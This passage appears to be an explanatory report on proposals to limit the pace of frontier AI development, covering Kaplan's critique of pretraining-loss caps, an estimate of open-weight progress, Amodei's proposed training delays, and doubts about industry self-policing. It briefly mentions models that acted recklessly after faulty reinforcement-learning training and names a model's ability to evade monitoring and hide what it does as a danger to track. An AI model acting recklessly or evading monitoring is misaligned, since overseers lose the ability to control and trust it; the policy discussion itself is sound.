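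Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures for the average penalty, known as pretraining loss, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most important problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns by trial and error. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

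Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents in which models acted recklessly.

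An independent estimate supports the main criticism. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a considerable slowdown, but it would not keep AI below any particular level of ability.

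Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers, since a model that can hide what it is doing is a problem whatever its perplexity. But they are harder to turn into a single number that rival companies could compare.

Amodei has also proposed limiting the speed of development with a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next generation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but they are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

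Karpf objects that the AI industry should not be policing itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Companies can also drop their safeguards. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. Amodei's partial answer is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily, and he wants governments to require it of other companies, because without a requirement a company can ask the evaluators to leave.
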